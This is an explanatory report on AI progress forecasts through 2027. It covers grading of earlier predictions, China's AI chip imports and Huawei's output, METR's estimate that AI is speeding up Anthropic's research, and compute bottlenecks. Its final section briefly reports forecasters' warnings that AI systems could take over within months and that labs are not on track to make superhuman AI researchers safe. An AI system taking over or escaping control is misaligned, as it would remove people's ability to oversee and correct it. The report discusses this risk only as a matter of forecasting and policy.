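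The 65% figure is an average that weights each category of prediction equally. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though the authors consider this a worse indicator.

The individual results vary a lot:

- **Programming tests.** The scenario expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
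- **Time horizons.** Horizons on coding tasks grew at 1.04 times the pace of the authors' central model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.
- **Money.** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- **Compute.** Growth was mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess in February was that no lab had done a run much larger than GPT-4.5's, but they were very unsure.

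The authors graded their own predictions, though they published the full list. The compute result is consistent with Epoch AI's figures. If compute grew at least as fast as expected but AI progress was slower than expected, the scenario must have been too optimistic about how much progress the compute would produce, or about how labs would use it. The next chapter covers the authors' current expectations.

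### Grunewald's forecast of Chinese imports

Erich Grunewald, an AI policy researcher, forecast that China would acquire 320,000 B300e in 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. About 60% would be legally imported H200s, 25% Huawei chips, and the rest smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad. The forecast excluded rented chips.

The table compares this with the estimates in earlier chapters, converted at 2.5 H100e per B300e. The smuggling estimate is very rough because it assumes that all $11 billion of suspicious shipments were AI servers.

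| Source of chips | Forecast for 2026 (B300e) | Later estimate (B300e) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal H200 imports | 190,000 | 8,000 (by August) | 24 times too high |
| Huawei | 80,000 | 350,000 | 4 times too low |
| Smuggling and Ascends made abroad | 50,000 | 240,000 | 5 times too low |
| Total | 320,000 | 600,000 | 2 times too low |

The total is at the top of Grunewald's interval, and counting other Chinese designers' chips would push it above. But the forecast of the total was much closer than the forecast of any of its parts. The errors may not have cancelled by chance, because when Chinese companies can't get chips legally, they have more reason to smuggle them, as they did after the H20 ban, or to buy Huawei's.

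The H200 forecast was reasonable when Washington had just agreed to the sales. According to Tom's Hardware, TrendForce projected in December 2025 that Chinese suppliers would get only about half of the country's high-end AI chip market in 2026, leaving plenty of room for imports. The Council on Foreign Relations wrote that month that China's refusal of H20s was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", most likely to get better chips. Beijing let in only about 2% of the better chips that Washington then offered.

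### Forecasts of Huawei's output

Forecasters disagreed about Huawei even while the chips were being made. The table gives numbers of finished chips.

| Source | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 | |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | under 1 million |
| Council on Foreign Relations, median case, December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million |
| Council on Foreign Relations, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million |
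| Epoch AI, later estimates | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The Council's aggressive case for 2025 now looks almost exactly right, although it was meant to be implausibly high, at double the highest public estimates the Council cited. The Council also cited a SemiAnalysis forecast of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. But the SemiAnalysis article, by Patel and colleagues, gives 805,000 for 2025. Its figure of 250,000 to 300,000 is the number of chips that Chinese memory would allow in 2026.

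Patel and colleagues' 2025 figure matches Epoch AI's, but this isn't strong confirmation because Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and warns readers not to take its ranges too literally. Huawei's revenue offers a partial check. The company expects its AI chip sales to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). This 60% rise is close to the 67% rise in compute that Epoch AI's estimates imply.

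Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025 unless it got more foreign memory. They were probably right about chips with high-bandwidth memory, of which Epoch AI expects about 750,000, but they missed the other 750,000, which use slower memory. Grunewald may have made the same mistake, since 80,000 B300e is roughly the compute of 260,000 Ascend 910Cs.

Most forecasts of Huawei's share of compute were too low as well. The Council's median case implies that Huawei would make about 2% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and its aggressive case implies 4%. Epoch AI now estimates just under 4%. IFP expected China to make 1 to 2% as much compute as the United States, and the current figure is probably around 3%. These errors matter little for the overall gap, because Huawei would still be far behind even if it made twice as many chips.

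### Production and policy

Chip production is fairly predictable a year or two ahead because it depends on factories that companies have already built or ordered. Dean could start from the expansion plans TSMC and SK Hynix had announced. Government policy can change much faster, and a forecaster has to guess what both Washington and Beijing will do.

IFP's forecasts for 2026 vary widely with US export policy, even though they assume the same manufacturing capacity for Nvidia and Huawei. If the US banned all AI chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any, it would gain 31 times as much compute as China during the year. If it approved sales of the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip, the ratio would be less than four.

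The actual outcome was somewhere in between. Washington didn't approve the B30A, Beijing kept out most of the H200s, and smugglers brought a lot of chips into China anyway. If buyers worldwide acquired 30 to 40 million H100e this year and 72% went to the United States, the United States gained about 13 to 17 times as much as China.

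## What do forecasters expect of AI progress through 2027?

Forecasts for 2027 differ widely. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers next year unless labs deliberately slow down. A panel of experts and superforecasters put a roughly comparable milestone in the late 2040s. Little of this disagreement is about chips. If labs get the compute they plan to have and research continues at its usual pace, progress in 2027 would be fairly normal. Forecasts of faster progress depend on evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research.

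### How compute enters the AI Futures Project's model

The project's model estimates how much effective compute (chips and better methods combined) a milestone requires, then simulates how quickly the leading lab reaches it. In the simulation, methods improve faster as AI takes over more of the research, so progress accelerates. Since August, the model has also accounted for the time a lab needs to train a new AI system before it benefits from better methods, which makes very sudden jumps less likely.

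The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading lab would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Nobody knows how much effective compute this takes. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimate it from METR's time horizons, from revenue, and from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's software engineers. They prefer uplift. In the simplest version of that method, Kokotajlo put uplift at 2x in August 2026 and expected the part above 1 to double every five months until uplift reached 20x. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

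The forecast date for the Automated Coder depends a lot on the uplift assumed at the start. Starting from the 4x uplift that Anthropic's employees reported in April would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study measured only 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thinks this is too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2x would delay the date to about May 2029.

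### How the forecast changed in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecast for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier. METR's time horizons were growing faster than the forecasters had expected. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one year. The table shows each forecaster's median date.

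| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The authors were very unsure of these dates. Lifland's 80% interval in August ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which focuses on a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). A lab with a SAR would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, the shortest forecast in the group was Kokotajlo's, which gave a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. Now all the authors think one will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all cognitive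 tasks before 2028.

They used several methods to estimate when a SAR will arrive:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the speed-up METR found | February 2027 |
| Extrapolating AI's research taste (its judgement of which experiments to run) | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating how much uplift each ECI point adds | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
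| Extrapolating the uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them rely on METR's new report about Anthropic or on Anthropic's own figures. In August, even the most aggressive version of the full model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November, and the forecasters haven't established what was wrong with it. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though probably not ones that would change the main conclusions.

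### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but didn't pay it.

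METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Nearly all of the earlier period came after a speed-up that Epoch AI dates to April 2024, so progress was already fast.

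METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues therefore estimate that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

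The estimate of 1.9 is not robust, though, since other ways of analysing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Epoch AI's public index fits the lower figure better, since GPT-6 Astra was almost exactly on the existing trend in September. But METR also saw results for unreleased Anthropic models.

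The 80% figure is a judgement, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to disclose how much the redactions mattered, and it describes the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader with full access might not reach the same number.

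The exact number matters to Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold at twofold acceleration. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI hadn't yet sped up its research by a factor of two. The private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic has since told investors that it may soon reach twofold acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. (Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment.)

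### What OpenAI measures

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, says the company now has an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often its agents finish the work that researchers give them. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code.

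If the odds of success keep rising at the same rate, the agents will complete about 87% of such tasks by December 2027. People would still have a lot to do, because these tasks are already defined, whereas a SAR would also have to choose the research questions and decide which results to trust. OpenAI says people still make those decisions, and expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its measurements of agents.

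The agents themselves don't yet need much of OpenAI's compute. The median researcher uses $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. At $4 per chip-hour, that would pay for 25 B300s running 24 hours a day, so a thousand such researchers would need about 1% of OpenAI's chips. The heaviest users spend about ten times as much as the median.

### Forecasts of different milestones

Many of the published dates refer to different things.

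| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated researcher | Advance AI research under human supervision | March 2028 (target) |
| Automated Coder | Matter more to a lab's coding than all its human engineers | November 2027 to January 2030 (August medians) |
| SAR | Replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
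| Forecasting Research Institute's milestone | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 to 2050 (medians) |

OpenAI's target is later than the AI Futures Project's forecast, even though OpenAI's milestone is easier. OpenAI may have chosen a target it is confident of meeting, but it knows more about its own research than outsiders do, and it isn't promising even a supervised AI researcher in 2027.

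In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events). Assuming that AI reaches the milestone this century, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The milestone is easier than beating top experts, but it covers every occupation, so slow progress in a single one could delay it for years. That probably explains only part of the two-decade gap. The panel also answered about half a year before METR's report, and some members may have changed their minds since.

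Other forecasters fall between these extremes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

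### What could hold research back

AI has increased researchers' output much more than it has sped up progress. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but METR finds only about a twofold acceleration in progress. METR (2026) found a similar pattern in a survey about AI use at work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but said the value of their work had risen only 1.4- to 2-fold. They expected AI to multiply that value by 2.5 in March 2027, up from 2 in March 2026. That growth is far slower than in the AI Futures Project's extrapolations.

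Experiments are one likely bottleneck. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles a lab's effective labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up 1.46-fold. To double the rate of progress with the same compute, the lab needs 3.5 times as much labour. If it doubles labour and compute together, the rate also doubles, but AI labour alone would have given less than half of that increase. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to expand its research compute as AI made its researchers more productive, and that AI therefore caused less than half of the acceleration.

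But a good reason to buy compute isn't evidence that Anthropic used more of it for research. Anthropic's total compute grew nearly sixfold in 2025 and perhaps 2.5- to 4-fold in 2026, by the estimates given earlier. So its research compute grew faster than before only if research got a larger share, and Anthropic was short of chips for customers at the time. Tadepalli could still be right, because METR ruled out training compute as an explanation, and training is only part of research compute.

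In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he did before METR's report, but he is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating without more chips. A twofold speed-up shows that a shortage of experiments has not yet stopped AI from helping, though the shortage could become serious later. Some new methods may also work only in larger training runs, as the Transformer results described earlier suggest. Automated researchers would then have to wait for more chips to benefit from those methods.

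Real-world testing could be slow too. Most of the evidence for acceleration comes from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica points out that this evidence may not apply to more complex work. A program can grade a mathematical proof in seconds, but finding out whether an AI has run a business well could take months. Slow testing matters less for a SAR than for AI that can do every job, because a lab can test many research ideas on its own computers. This difference may be one reason some people expect AI research to be automated soon but most other professions much later.

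### 2027 with and without faster research

The effect of chips can be roughly separated from that of AI-assisted research. Based on the earlier estimates of how fast training compute has grown and how much it improves models, compute contributed about 6 to 10 of the 14 ECI points that the best models have gained each year. Better methods contributed the other 4 to 8.

OpenAI's compute roughly tripled in 2026 and may double in 2027. Because most models released in 2027 will use chips installed before the second half of the year, the table assumes that training compute triples. The last two rows add the effect of AI on a normal year's progress, first using METR's estimate for all developers and then its estimate for Anthropic. Both rows assume that AI causes 80% of the acceleration.

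| What happens in 2027 | ECI points gained |
|---|---|
| Training compute triples, but methods stay the same | 4–7 |
| Methods also improve at their usual rate | 11–12 |
| AI adds another 30% of a normal year's progress | 15–17 |
| AI adds another 70% | 20–22 |

Compute alone would therefore provide as much progress as three to six months at the recent rate. With ordinary research, progress in 2027 would be slightly slower than in recent years. With the speed-up METR estimates for Anthropic, the best models would improve about as much in one year as they did from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. AI can't quickly add chips, so that speed-up would require methods to improve two to four times as fast as usual. This is why Lifland and colleagues consider a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress much more impressive than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

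The acceleration itself doesn't grow during the year in any of the rows. Cotra finds that a naive extrapolation in which it does grow leads to superintelligence within a year. But a SAR in 2027 doesn't strictly require growing acceleration. One of Lifland and colleagues' simpler methods predicts a SAR by the end of 2027 even though it assumes that progress continues at its current pace.

### Would automated research make a compute lead decisive?

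A lab with ten times as many chips usually doesn't have ten times as many good researchers, which limits how much the chips help. In Greenblatt's formula, a tenfold lead in research compute with equal staff makes software progress 2.8 times as fast. If AI does all the research, a lab can use its compute to run AI researchers as well as experiments. A tenfold lead in compute then gives the lab ten times the research labour and ten times the compute for experiments, and its software progress is ten times as fast.

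Anthropic's *2028* (2026) also argues that a compute advantage compounds into better methods, and then into a durable lead in AI. The formula exaggerates this effect because it doesn't account for new ideas getting harder to find as a lab moves ahead, or for the follower learning from the leader. Chinese labs have learned a great deal from American ones, and they could use American models for their own research if those models are on sale.

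If Chinese labs stay seven months behind but progress becomes 1.9 times as fast, the gap in ability would grow from about 8 ECI points to nearly 16. How much that lead matters depends on what the leader can do with it before the follower catches up. Rhodium Group considers the central question in the debate over export controls to be whether fully automated AI research would give the first country to reach it a decisive lead or have more gradual effects.

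Theft could also erase the lead. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American lab trains a SAR soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model's weights. China would then need chips only to run the SAR and continue the research. The United States would lose the head start it gained from months of work on the model, but it would still benefit from having far more chips.

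### Anthropic's scenarios and Jensen Huang's view

Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the US has stopped chip smuggling and the rental of restricted chips abroad, and has made it much harder to distil American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese models, and the lead is growing. In the second, the US has left these routes open or relaxed its controls further. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China benefits more from them by adopting AI faster at home and selling cheaper systems abroad.

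The second scenario is close to the present situation, while the first would require a large change. As calculated earlier, even a twentyfold compute lead would add only a few months to China's lag if both sides kept using the same methods. A lead of 12 to 24 months therefore requires American labs to keep their methods secret, or automated research to greatly increase the effect of the compute lead. The November rule on rentals deals with only part of this.

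Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, takes the opposite view. According to Rhodium Group, he and his allies see AI that improves AI as another step in normal technological development. If they are right, a lead of a few months in 2027 has no special importance, and the US gives up sales and influence in China for little in return. METR's finding is evidence that something unusual is happening, but it doesn't show that the first lab to automate its research would get a lasting lead.

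Nvidia and Anthropic also have a stake in how soon people expect powerful AI. Nvidia's sales to China are easier to defend if no single year is decisive, while forecasts of very powerful AI by 2028 help Anthropic justify its enormous spending on compute. But Anthropic also wants limits on how fast frontier labs, including itself, can advance, even though those limits would cost it money.

### Proposals to slow down

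The AI Futures Project assumes in its dates that nobody deliberately slows down much. But it thinks labs aren't on track to make a SAR safe, and it wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, also calls for a pause and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Two such waits in 2027 would delay a lab by at most four to six months, because its researchers could keep working with the older model. A SAR that would otherwise arrive between July and September might come between November 2027 and March 2028.

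Such a delay could also use up more than half of a seven-month lead over China if Chinese labs didn't slow down too. Rhodium Group says this is why people who want to pace American development also tend to want the strictest chip controls. Anthropic has the same problem with its American competitors, and says it would slow down or pause only if other labs near the frontier verifiably did so too, according to Tom's Hardware.

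Tadepalli favours limits on research compute. But Greenblatt's formula implies that halving a lab's research compute would slow its software progress by only 27%, and that halving its progress would require a cut of nearly 80%. Such a limit would also be as hard to enforce as the November rule's exemption for recommender systems, because labs can use the same chips to run experiments and to serve customers.
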